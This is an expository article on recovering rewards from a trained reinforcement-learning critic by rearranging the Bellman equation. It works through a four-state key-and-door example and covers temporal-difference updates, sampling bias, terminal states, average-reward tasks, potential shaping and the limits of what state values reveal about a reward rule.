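# Recovering rewards by inverting the Bellman equation on a trained critic

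## Rewards, values and critics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. A designer writes a rule that gives positive rewards for some events and negative rewards for others, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Many training methods also train a critic, a function that takes a situation and returns the total reward the agent can expect to collect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. Under the right conditions, someone who has the critic but not the reward rule can recover the individual rewards from these expected totals by rearranging the Bellman equation.

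### States, actions and payments

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, rewards, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state therefore has to include anything about the past that affects them. For example, if a door opens only for an agent with a key, the state has to include whether the agent has the key.

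A policy π is the agent's way of choosing. It gives, for each state, the probability π(a|s) of taking each action.

Papers differ on what a reward may depend on. The simplest form, r(s), assigns one number to each state, so an agent in s gets the same reward whatever it does. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (2017) uses this form, defining r(s) as the immediate reward of state s. The form r(s,a) lets the reward vary with the action, and r(s,a,s′) lets it vary with the outcome as well. A slot machine's reward must take the form r(s,a,s′), because the same pull of the lever pays on some outcomes and not on others.

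Averaging leads from the fuller forms to the plainer ones. Weight r(s,a,s′) by the transition probabilities and the result is r(s,a), the expected payment for an action. Average that again, over the actions that the policy takes, and one number per state remains:

r_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) r(s,a,s′)

The state-level expected reward r_π(s) looks like r(s), which depends only on the environment, but r_π(s) also depends on the policy. If the agent starts to favour a different action, r_π(s) can change even though the reward rule stays the same.

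In r(s,a) notation, a reward belongs to the state the agent leaves and the action it takes there. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the example of a rabbit on a two-by-two grid. The rabbit moves north from cell B to cell D, finds a carrot there and receives +10. The +10 belongs to B and the action "move north", although most people would call D the rewarding cell. From here on, "a state's reward" means the reward the agent receives on leaving that state.

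### The key-and-door example

A four-state environment is small enough to work through by hand. At Start, the agent can either fetch a key, which gives a reward of −1, or leave, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. With the key, it walks to a door for a reward of 0. Opening the door gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. The policy gives "fetch" and "leave" equal probability, and the agent has no choice in the other states.

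| State | Action | Probability under the policy | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | fetch | 0.5 | Key | −1 |
| Start | leave | 0.5 | End | +1 |
| Key | (only one) | 1 | Door | 0 |
| Door | (only one) | 1 | End | 10 |

End leads only to itself, with a reward of 0. Every action here has a single possible outcome, so r(s,a) and r(s,a,s′) are equal. The state-level expected reward is 10 at Door and 0 everywhere else, including Start, where the −1 and the +1 cancel.

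The third and fourth columns make up the policy's transition matrix, P_π, which lists the probability of moving from each state to each next state when the policy chooses the actions. Its row for Start has 0.5 under Key and 0.5 under End. Key leads to Door with probability 1, and Door leads to End with probability 1.

### From rewards to values

The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, with each reward multiplied by the discount γ once for every step it lies in the future. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, and the third by γ². The key-and-door example uses γ = 0.9. Discounting keeps the return finite even when a run never ends. At that discount, as Santana works out, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

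A run from Start that takes "leave" has a return of 1, and one that takes "fetch" has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from s when the agent follows π. For Start, it is the average of those two returns, 4.05.

The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. At Start the two action values are 7.1 and 1, and the state value is their average, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) uses rewards that depend only on the state and writes an action's value as R(s) plus the discounted value expected at the next state, so two actions in the same state differ in value only because of where they lead. In the key-and-door example, the actions also differ in their immediate reward.

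Adding up whole runs is feasible for four states. In larger environments the runs branch too much, and some never end. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, avoids the problem by looking only one step ahead:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ V^π(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state equals the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value expected at the state after it. With the averages already defined it shrinks to

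V^π = r_π + γ P_π V^π

where P_π V^π gives, for each state, the average value of the state that follows.

There is one such equation per state and one unknown value per state. For bounded rewards and a discount below 1 the system has exactly one bounded solution, a fact that *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states for the action-value version of the equation. So the rewards, the transition probabilities, the policy and the discount together fix every value. For the key-and-door example one can solve the system from the end backwards:

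- V(End) = 0
- V(Door) = 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10
- V(Key) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- V(Start) = 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 9) + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.5 × 7.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.05

These are the values of one particular policy. With the same rewards, Start would have a value of 7.1 if the agent always fetched the key and 1 if it always left. Key and Door would still have values of 9 and 10, because the agent has no choices left to make once it has the key.

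### What a critic stores

Solving the equations requires the transition probabilities, which are unknown in most applications, and one equation per state, which is infeasible when each state is a camera image. Training methods therefore estimate the values from experience. A critic, written V̂, is a trained estimate of V^π. It can be a table with one entry per state if the problem is small, but for large problems it is usually a neural network that takes a description of the state and returns a number. The name comes from actor-critic methods, in which the actor (the policy) chooses actions and the critic scores the resulting states. Proximal Policy Optimization, which Santana counts among the most widely used algorithms for controlling robots and virtual characters, is an actor-critic method.

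One could train a critic by waiting until each run is over and moving the estimates towards the returns that followed. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. Sutton (1988) introduced these methods and gave the first formal results about them, and he stressed that learning to predict needs no special teacher, because the ordinary sequence of observations supplies the training examples. After each step from s to s′ with reward R, the simplest method makes the update

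V̂(s) ← V̂(s) + α [ R + γ V̂(s′) − V̂(s) ]

The target, R + γV̂(s′), is the reward received plus the critic's discounted estimate of the value of the next state, s′. The bracketed term is the difference between this target and the old estimate, and the step size α sets how much of that difference the update removes.

In the key-and-door example, suppose all entries start at 0, α is 0.5, and the first three runs all take "fetch".

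| After run | V̂(Start) | V̂(Key) | V̂(Door) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

In the first run, the reward of 10 affects only the entry for Door. In the second run, the entry for Key rises to 2.25. The step out of Key had no reward, so the whole increase comes from Door's estimate from the first run. The reward first affects the entry for Start in the third run. With more runs, Door approaches 10 and Key approaches 9. The entry for Start keeps moving, because every "fetch" moves it towards 7.1 and every "leave" moves it towards 1. It settles at 4.05 only if the step size shrinks during training.

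Each update adds the reward and the discounted next estimate to form a target, moves the entry toward it, and stores neither part separately. After training, Key's entry is 9 because a reward of 10 is one step away, but it would also be 9 if Key gave an immediate reward of 9 and led nowhere. Door's entry of 10 is also ambiguous on its own, since it could come from a single reward of 10 or from a reward of 1 at every step forever. Waiting for complete returns would not help, because a return is already a sum of rewards. Any information about individual rewards must therefore come from comparing the critic's entries with one another.

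### Paying reward and leading to reward

For the four states, the expected reward and the value compare as follows.

| State | Expected reward r_π(s) | Value V^π(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 4.05 |
| Key | 0 | 9 |
| Door | 10 | 10 |
| End | 0 | 0 |

Key has the second-highest value in the environment but a reward of zero. Its value of 9 is the right forecast for an agent that is about to open the door, and such forecasts are useful for choosing actions, but they don't measure the reward of the state itself. Someone who read the critic as a map of what the designer rewards would conclude that holding a key earns almost as much as opening the door, a mistake that can cause problems once the environment changes.

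A state's value can also be lower than its reward. Santana, adapting a standard textbook grid, describes a cell A that gives a reward of 10 and then moves the agent to a cell near the edge, where bumping into the boundary gives a reward of -1. Under a policy that moves at random, the value of A is below 10 because the expected penalties from later bumps outweigh any expected later gains. A second cell, B, gives a reward of 5 and moves the agent to a better position, so its value is above 5. No fixed correction can therefore turn values into rewards, because the gap between them depends on what follows each state under the policy.

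People want to recover the reward because it separates the outcomes the designer rewarded from the steps that merely lead to them, while a critic assigns value to both. Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to infer rewards, usually starts from behaviour. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, for example, aims to recover the reward function that explains an agent's observed actions. Some methods use value functions as an intermediate step. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) learns value functions first, then trains a reward function to agree with them through the Bellman equation. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses a related inversion in a proof to construct a reward for which a given action-value function is the optimal one.

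A trained critic already provides the values, so nobody has to infer them from behaviour. In the key-and-door example, a perfect critic gives the values 4.05, 9, 10 and 0, and the task is to recover the rewards 0, 0, 10 and 0 from them.

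## The inversion step by step

The Bellman equation V^π = r_π + γP_πV^π contains the reward as a separate term. Subtracting γP_πV^π from both sides isolates it:

r_π = V^π − γP_πV^π = (I − γP_π)V^π

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of values unchanged. For one state, the equation reads

r_π(s) = V^π(s) − γ Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

The first term is all the reward expected from s onwards. The subtracted term is all the reward expected from the next state onwards, discounted by one step. Their difference is the reward expected on the step between the two states.

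Putting a critic V̂ in place of V^π gives the recovered reward, r̂ = V̂ − γP_πV̂. If the critic is exact, r̂ equals the state-level expected reward r_π; if not, its errors carry over into r̂. The calculation has four inputs:

- the critic V̂
- the dynamics, P(s′|s,a)
- the policy π whose returns the critic estimates
- the discount γ used in the critic's training

The subtraction uses no observed rewards. *SequenceMatch* (2023), a paper on training language models by imitation, calls the corresponding map for action values the inverse Bellman operator. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, uses the same subtraction as the last step in a method that infers rewards from recorded choices. That method must first work out the values from the choices, whereas a critic supplies them directly.

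One can also solve the Bellman equation for the dynamics instead of the reward. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) takes an agent's action values, policy and rewards as known and infers where each action leads. This is harder because each action in each state has an unknown probability for every possible next state, and one reward function gives only one equation for all of them. In finite environments with random outcomes, the paper's guarantee requires at least as many reward functions as there are states. Recovering the reward takes only one critic, because each state has one unknown and one equation.

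### The rewards behind the key-and-door values

With the exact values 4.05, 9, 10 and 0 and the discount of 0.9, the calculation takes one line per state.

| State | Value | Expected value of the next state | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.05 | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5 | 4.05 − 0.9 × 4.5 = 0 |
| Key | 9 | 10 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Door | 10 | 0 | 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 10 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 0 |

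These are the expected rewards from the first section. Key's value of 9 disappears because all of it came from Door.

The dynamics also determine which reward a critic entry implies, since the same entry can be consistent with different rewards. If Key led straight to End, its entry of 9 would give a recovered reward of 9 − 0 = 9. If Door led back to itself forever, its entry of 10 would give 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, a reward of 1 at every step.

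### Why no matrix has to be inverted

"Inverting the Bellman equation" sounds like a large computation, but the expensive matrix inverse belongs to the opposite direction, from rewards to values. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes that direction as

V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π, with (I − γP_π)⁻¹ = I + γP_π + (γP_π)² + …

Each term of the series covers one step further ahead, so a state's value can depend on rewards anywhere the agent might eventually go. For Start, the series gives a weight of 1 to its own reward, 0.45 to Key's and 0.405 to Door's. Door's weight is 0.5 × 0.81 because the agent gets there half the time and the discount over two steps is 0.81. Door's reward of 10 therefore adds 4.05 to Start's value.

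Multiplying the values by I − γP_π itself, not its inverse, gives the rewards. The row for Start has 1 under Start, −0.45 under Key, 0 under Door and −0.45 under End. Door's entry is 0 because the agent can't get there from Start in one step. Door contributes to Start's value through Key, so subtracting 0.45 times Key's value removes that contribution.

Computing the reward at s therefore requires only the critic's outputs for s and its possible successors. If s has two possible successors, this takes three evaluations of the critic. An investigator can compute the reward at a single state without mapping the rest of the environment, which matters most when the states are camera images.

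### Averaging over sampled next states

Where the transition probabilities are unknown, one can replace the expectation with an average over n next states observed after s in a simulator or a log of runs:

r̂(s) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i [ V̂(s) − γV̂(s′_i) ]

The next states must come from steps where π chose the action. At Start, half of them are Key and half are End. A sample of Key gives 4.05 − 0.9 × 9 = −4.05, and a sample of End gives 4.05 − 0 = 4.05. Neither value is close to the expected reward of 0, and they don't match the two actions' rewards of −1 and +1 either. But their mean is 0, and the typical error of an average over n samples is 4.05/√n, or about 0.4 after 100 samples. At Key and Door, one sample is enough because only one next state is possible.

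The average is unbiased for any number of samples because the formula only multiplies V̂(s′) by a constant and subtracts it, and taking the expectation before or after these operations gives the same result.

It does not pass through a square. Suppose someone wants to test whether Start's reward is zero and, to stop positive and negative samples from cancelling, averages their squares. Both possible samples have a square of 16.4, so the average is 16.4 however long the log is, although the squared reward is 0. In general,

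E[(V̂(s) − γV̂(s′))²] = r̂(s)² + γ² Var[V̂(s′)]

where the variance measures how much the critic's output varies across the possible next states. At Start it is 20.25, and 0.81 × 20.25 = 16.4. Kang proves the corresponding identity for a squared training loss and stresses that more data does not shrink the extra term.

Averaging the n samples at a state before squaring divides the bias by n. Another remedy is to draw two independent next states from the same state and multiply the two samples. At Start the product is 16.4 half the time and −16.4 the other half, which averages to the correct 0. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) traces this "double sampling" to Baird (1995) but notes that data from natural environments rarely contain two such draws. A simulator that can return to a chosen state can produce both.

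*Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that double sampling is unnecessary in deterministic systems. For a state-value critic, however, the policy must also be deterministic. In the key-and-door example, every action has a single outcome, but the squares at Start are still misleading because the policy chooses between two actions at random.

Squaring is harmless when we fit a reward function g(s) to the single samples by least squares, a natural approach when states rarely repeat. The critic stays fixed, so the variance term is the same for every candidate g, and the best fit is still the recovered reward. Squaring causes trouble when we train the critic itself on the squared loss, because training can then lower the loss by making the critic's outputs at the possible next states more alike.

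### One reward for each value function

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the policy, dynamics and discount are fixed, two different rewards that depend only on the state the agent leaves cannot produce the same values. This result is a step in a longer proof in their appendix.

For any value function V, the formula (I − γP_π)V gives one reward for each state, and V satisfies the Bellman equation for that reward. Conversely, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution for any such reward, so value functions and state-level rewards correspond one to one.

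*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a short proof of uniqueness in the second direction for action values, and it works equally well for state values. Suppose two value functions belong to the same reward, and let x be their difference. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives x = γP_πx. Let m be the size of the largest entry of x. Each entry of P_πx is an average of entries of x, so its size is at most m, and the entries of γP_πx have size at most γm. Hence m ≤ γm. Since the discount γ is below 1, m must be 0, so the two value functions are the same.

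Nothing here depends on the number of states being finite, provided that the values are bounded.

A critic therefore constrains the state-level reward more tightly than behaviour does. Skalse and Abate mainly study inference from a policy, where several rewards typically fit the same behaviour. Kang describes one family of such rewards, formed by choosing any number Φ(s) for each state, adding it to the reward for leaving s, and subtracting the discounted Φ expected at the next state. If Φ is 1 at Key and 0 elsewhere, leaving Key gives a reward of 1, and fetching the key gives −1.9 instead of −1. The action value of "fetch" is still −1.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.1, so an agent that chooses by action values has no reason to behave differently. But the exact value of Key rises from 9 to 10, and the inversion returns 1 at Key and −0.45 at Start, which are the correct expected rewards under the altered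 rule.

A drawback of this result is that every critic, however badly trained, is the exact value function of some reward, because the formula can be applied to any list of numbers.

The half-trained critic from the first section, after its three runs, has the entries 0.14, 4.5, 8.75 and 0. Inverting it gives these rewards:

| State | Half-trained critic | Recovered reward | True expected reward |
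|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.14 | −1.89 | 0 |
| Key | 4.5 | −3.38 | 0 |
| Door | 8.75 | 8.75 | 10 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the environment really gave a reward of −3.38 for walking from Key to Door, 4.5 would be the right value for Key. The critic and its recovered reward always satisfy the Bellman equation, because the calculation defines the reward as whatever makes the equation hold. Checking one against the other therefore doesn't test the critic. Testing it requires outside information, such as the known reward at a few states.

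### Terminal states and γ = 1

A terminal state has a value of 0 because the run ends there. A table that starts at 0 keeps the correct value for End, since no update changes that entry. A neural network may output any number for End, because training usually never uses its output for a terminal state. If a network returned 3 for End and the inversion used that number, the recovered reward at Door would be 10 − 0.9 × 3 = 7.3 instead of 10. The inversion therefore has to use 0 in place of the network's output wherever a run truly ends. If a run only hits a time limit, and the critic's training treated the cut-off as an interruption, the value of the next state stays in the formula.

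In tasks where every run ends, designers sometimes set γ to 1, which counts all rewards in full. The exact values in the key-and-door example are then 5 at Start and 10 at both Key and Door. The inversion still recovers the rewards, giving 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 at Start, 10 − 10 = 0 at Key, and 10 at Door.

The uniqueness proof must change, however, because without a discount the bound m ≤ γm becomes m ≤ m, which is always true. The proof relies instead on the certainty of reaching the terminal state. If x is again the difference between two value functions for the same reward, then x = P_πx, and applying the matrix repeatedly gives x = P_πⁿx for every n. As n grows, all the probability moves to the terminal state, where x is 0, so x must be 0 everywhere. In the key-and-door example, three steps are enough.

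This argument would fail if the policy could circle forever between two rooms, because raising the values of both rooms by 100 would not change the recovered rewards.

Discounted tasks fit the same pattern. *Quotient-Categorical Representations for Bellman-Compatible Average-Reward Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Pourghani and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction in which a run stops with probability 1 − γ after each reward, and the rewards up to that point count in full. At γ = 0.9, such a run lasts ten steps on average. A discount below 1 guarantees that the run ends in any environment, so the discounted result needs no condition on the dynamics.

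### Tasks that never end

Without a discount or an ending, the total reward usually grows without limit. The usual remedy is to measure each reward against the long-run average reward per step, r̄. The values then satisfy the Poisson equation,

v = r_π − r̄ + P_πv

and describe how much better or worse than average the agent can expect to do from each state. Kaya and colleagues note that the solution is unique only up to a constant, provided that the agent can get from every state to every other. Adding 5 to every value adds 5 to both sides.

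That constant does not affect the inversion, because it cancels in v − P_πv. However, the subtraction gives r_π − r̄, the reward relative to its average, so it does not recover r̄ itself.

To see this in numbers, suppose End led back to Start with a reward of 0, so that the key-and-door runs repeated forever. A round takes four steps if the agent fetches the key and two if it leaves, three on average, and earns 5 on average. The average reward is 5/3, about 1.67 per step. Setting the value of Start to 0 gives the following:

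| State | Value relative to Start | v − P_πv | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −1.67 | 0 |
| Key | 5 | −1.67 | 0 |
| Door | 6.67 | 8.33 | 10 |
| End | −1.67 | −1.67 | 0 |

Every recovered reward is too low by 1.67. The differences between states are right, with Door still 10 above the others. The inversion can't recover the absolute level of the rewards, because a critic for a task with every reward 100 higher would have the same values.

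Some training methods estimate the missing average reward alongside the values. One is differential temporal-difference learning, whose convergence *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) analyses. Adding the estimate to every recovered reward restores the correct level. If only the critic is available, one known reward is enough. Someone who knows that walking from Key to Door gives zero reward can see that the recovered reward at Key is 1.67 too low, and add 1.67 there and at the other three states.

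## What a state-value critic cannot reveal

With a perfect critic and perfect inputs, the inversion returns exactly r_π(s), which is r(s,a,s′) averaged over the policy's actions and the next states that follow each action. The designer's reward rule may contain much more than this average. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the state value itself contains the same two averages. It writes the average over actions as an integral because a robot's actions can vary continuously, in which case one number averages infinitely many rewards.

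In a finite environment with |S| states and |A| actions, the full reward rule r(s,a,s′) has up to |S|·|A|·|S| unknown rewards, but the critic gives only |S| equations. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is up to ten million unknowns and 1,000 equations. If rewards depend only on the state and action, there are still 10,000 unknowns.

Once the values are known, the Bellman equation for state s contains only the rewards for leaving s. If several of those rewards are unknown, there is only one equation for all of them, because the equations for other states don't constrain them.

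Most environments have fewer unknowns than the maximum because many transitions are impossible. The key-and-door example has four unknown rewards, for fetching the key, leaving, walking to the door and opening it. The Key and Door states each have one action and one next state, so their equations give the exact rewards, 0 and 10. The Start state has two rewards but only one equation, which determines only that they sum to 0.

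### Opposite best actions from one critic

Suppose "fetch" gives a reward of −c and "leave" gives +c, where c can be any number. The original example has c = 1. The value of Start is

V(Start) = 0.5 × (−c + 0.9 × 9) + 0.5 × (c + 0) = 4.05

The c cancels, and it doesn't appear in the values of Key and Door. Every choice of c therefore produces the critic values 4.05, 9, 10 and 0, and the inversion returns the rewards 0, 0, 10 and 0.

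The two action values do depend on c. Fetching the key has value 8.1 − c and leaving has value c, so fetching is better only when c is below 4.05. At c = 1 the values are 7.1 and 1, so the agent should fetch the key. At c = 6 they are 2.1 and 6, so it should leave. The critic cannot be used to tell which of these environments it came from.

In any state where the policy mixes several actions, a state-value critic fixes only the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Any action values with that average give rewards that fit the critic, after subtracting from each the discounted value expected at the next state. One action can therefore be better than another by any amount, unless something else limits the size of the rewards.

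The rewards for actions that the policy never takes are even less constrained. Suppose the agent at Door could also smash the door, but the policy does so with probability 0. The reward for smashing it could be 1,000 or −1,000, and V(Door) would still be 10. If a policy always takes the same action in a state, the average over actions has only one term. The inversion then returns the expected reward of that action and gives no information about the alternatives.

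### Evaluating the same policy and other policies

The recovered reward is enough to answer questions about the policy π itself. Putting it back into the Bellman equation returns the critic's values, but we can also use it to find what those values leave open, such as when the reward arrives. A run from Start has an expected reward of 0 on the first step, 0 on the second and 5 on the third, since half the runs reach the door. We can also compute π's values at a different discount. At γ = 0.5, they are 10 at Door, 5 at Key and 1.25 at Start, whatever c is.

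*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) offers a general way to describe these uses. A model here is a reward function together with transition probabilities. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is the same under both models for every policy and every function in those sets. A model with the true dynamics, in which every action in s earns r̂(s), is value equivalent to the real environment for the policy π and all functions of the state.

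Models that are equivalent under one policy may not be equivalent under others. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) cites a proof by Grimm and colleagues that only the true model qualifies when equivalence is required for all policies and all functions. Requiring it for fewer policies can only enlarge the group of equivalent models. A critic covers a single policy, so the group is large.

If a new policy fetches the key with probability p, its true value at Start is 8.1p + (1 − 2p)c. Someone who has only the recovered reward might assign 0 to both actions at Start, which is equivalent to assuming that c is 0. They would then predict a value of 8.1p.

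| Probability of "fetch" | True value, c = 1 | True value, c = 6 | Predicted from r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| 0.6 | 4.66 | 3.66 | 4.86 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

The prediction is correct at p = 0.5, the original policy, and its error grows in proportion to the distance of p from 0.5. If the rewards are moderate, the error is small for policies close to the original, so the recovered reward may still give a usable estimate of their value.

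The recovered reward is much less reliable for choosing how to change the policy. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 appears to add 0.81 to the value, but if c is 6, the change lowers it by 0.39. An agent trained from scratch on the recovered reward would always fetch the key. With c at 6, it would earn 2.1, about half of what the original policy earns by choosing at random.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

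Averaging over next states also hides information. Suppose opening the door leads to a vault or an empty closet with equal probability, and the run ends in both cases. One designer gives a reward of 10 for opening the door, whatever is behind it. Another gives 20 for the vault and 0 for the closet. The expected reward is 10 under both rules, so the critic is the same.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of change S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. It covers every change to r(s,a,s′) that keeps the expected reward of each state-action pair the same. A designer can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another, as long as the two changes cancel when weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Rewards for impossible outcomes can change freely.

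Information is similarly lost when the reward itself is random. If opening the door always led to the same room but a coin toss decided whether the reward was 20 or 0, the value of Door would again be 10. Skalse and colleagues point out that most of reinforcement learning uses only expected rewards, so most applications are unaffected. An application that penalises risk would be affected, because it has to distinguish a certain 10 from an even chance of 20 or 0.

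Redistribution also matters when someone reuses a reward rule in an environment with different dynamics. If the probability of the vault rises to 0.9, the expected reward for opening the door stays at 10 under one designer's rule but rises to 18 under the other's. More extreme rules fit the original critic equally well. A reward of −127.5 for the vault and 147.5 for the closet averages 10 at even odds, but −100 at the new odds.

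Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any expected rewards chosen for the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function matches the true one on every expected reward in the old environment and produces the chosen values in the new one. The proof uses the fact that two different probability distributions over next states are linearly independent, so the same rewards can satisfy the old and new requirements at once. The result depends on rewards of the form r(s,a,s′), because a reward that is the same for every outcome of an action has the same expected value under any transition probabilities.

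If the designer's rule depends only on the state the agent leaves, neither average loses information, and r̂ equals that rule, as the uniqueness result in the previous section implies. Skalse and colleagues warn that restricting the form of the reward means assuming something about the designer's rule that may be false.

Adding states to an environment can always make its rewards depend only on the state. In the key-and-door example, the new states could be "about to fetch" and "about to leave", with rewards of −1 and +1. But a critic trained on the original four states has no values for the new ones, so adding them doesn't recover the missing rewards.

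### Rewards on arrival

Some rules attach the reward to the state in which the agent arrives, so that r depends only on s′. The state-level expected reward is then the average of r over the next states:

r_π(s) = Σ_s′ P_π(s,s′) r(s′)

The inversion returns this average, P_πr. Getting from there to r requires the inverse of the transition matrix P_π, which may not exist.

The key-and-door rewards don't fit this form as they stand, because leaving gives 1, opening the door gives 10, and both lead to End. Splitting End into two terminal states, Outside and Treasure, solves the problem. The arrival rewards are then −1 at Key, 0 at Door, +1 at Outside and 10 at Treasure. From the exact critic, the inversion gives the following equations:

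- at Start, 0.5 × r(Key) + 0.5 × r(Outside) = 0
- at Key, r(Door) = 0
- at Door, r(Treasure) = 10

We can recover the rewards for Door and Treasure exactly, since each is the only state that can follow some other state. We learn only that the rewards for Key and Outside sum to 0. No state leads to Start, so the reward for arriving there appears in no equation. Start's column of P_π contains only zeros, so the matrix has no inverse.

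In other environments the inverse exists. Suppose an agent moves between two rooms forever, staying with probability 0.6 and switching with probability 0.4. If the inversion returns 6 in the first room and 4 in the second, the rewards for arriving in them must be 10 and 0, respectively. If staying and switching were equally likely, the inversion would return 5 in both rooms, and we could not tell which room had the reward.

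This difficulty depends only on when the reward is counted. If the return from s starts with the reward for being in s, before the agent moves, the reward function has the form r(s) and the inversion recovers it directly.

### Several rewards paid at the same state

Designers often build a reward by adding several terms, such as a bonus for finishing a task and a penalty for using energy. The critic is trained on returns in which these terms are already summed, so the inversion can recover only their total. If opening the door gave 12 for the treasure and −2 for the effort, the inversion would give 10 at Door, as it would for 15 and −5.

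The inversion can separate terms that apply in different states. A penalty for walking would appear at Key and a bonus for the treasure would appear at Door, although both affect the value of Start. When two terms apply to the same step, the inversion recovers only their sum.

The sum also includes rewards that come from the training method rather than the task. Some methods add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice of action unpredictable. With a weight of 1, an even choice between two actions earns a bonus of ln 2, about 0.69. If a critic were trained on returns that include the bonus at each state, its value at Start would be 4.74 instead of 4.05, and the inversion would return 0.69 there instead of 0. Someone who didn't know about the bonus would mistake the 0.69 for part of the task's reward.

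### What action values determine

Action values avoid the average over actions. One can rearrange their Bellman equation in the same way as the one for state values:

Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) r(s,a,s′) = Q^π(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

In the key-and-door example, this gives 7.1 − 0.9 × 9 = −1 for "fetch" and 1 − 0 = 1 for "leave". The left-hand side still contains the average over next states. Skalse and colleagues prove that action values determine the reward up to redistribution over next states.

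State values can't determine the reward more precisely than action values do, because anyone with the action values and the policy can compute the state values. Skalse and Abate state the general rule that an object computed from another is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the original. The ±c example shows that state values are strictly more ambiguous, since changing c alters the action values but not the state values.

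### Potential shaping

Behaviour leaves a different kind of ambiguity. Choose a number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 at terminal states, and change the reward to

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, with Φ as the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 and showed that it preserves the best policies. The family of rewards from Kang's lecture note in the previous section differs only in the sign of Φ and in averaging over next states.

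Over a whole run, almost all the added terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and discounting multiplies this by γ, so its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first step. The same happens at every later step. After n steps, what remains is γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀), and the first of these terms shrinks to zero as n grows. Every return from s₀ therefore changes by exactly −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Skalse and colleagues list the consequences:

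- V^π(s) becomes V^π(s) − Φ(s)
- Q^π(s,a) becomes Q^π(s,a) − Φ(s)
- the differences between actions in the same state don't change

The previous section's example amounts to a potential of −1 at Key. It raised the value of Key from 9 to 10 but didn't change which action was better at Start. The inversion returned the altered rewards. Any nonzero potential changes the value of at least one state, so exact state values rule out potential shaping, even though they don't distinguish between the actions.

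The same applies to the overall level of the rewards. In a discounted task that never ends, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to every reward when γ is 0.9. This gives the agent no reason to behave differently, but it raises every state value by 10.

### What behaviour determines

How much an observer can learn from behaviour depends on how the agent turns values into choices. An optimal agent takes only the best actions, so if it always fetches the key, an observer can conclude that "fetch" is at least as good as "leave". This holds for every c up to 4.05.

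A soft-optimal agent reveals more because its action probabilities depend on how much better one action is than another. It maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, so it takes every action with some probability. With c = 1 and a weight of 1 on the bonus, it would fetch the key about 99.8% of the time. The natural logarithm of those odds is 6.1, which is exactly the difference between the two action values, 7.1 and 1.

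The levels of the action values remain unknown. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* explains that a soft-optimal policy depends only on the differences between action values, so adding the same amount to every action's value in a state leaves the policy unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states. Kang stresses that the ambiguity is a property of the model, so a better estimator can't remove it.

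*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out all the rewards r(s,a) that fit a given soft-optimal policy:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + f(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) f(s′)

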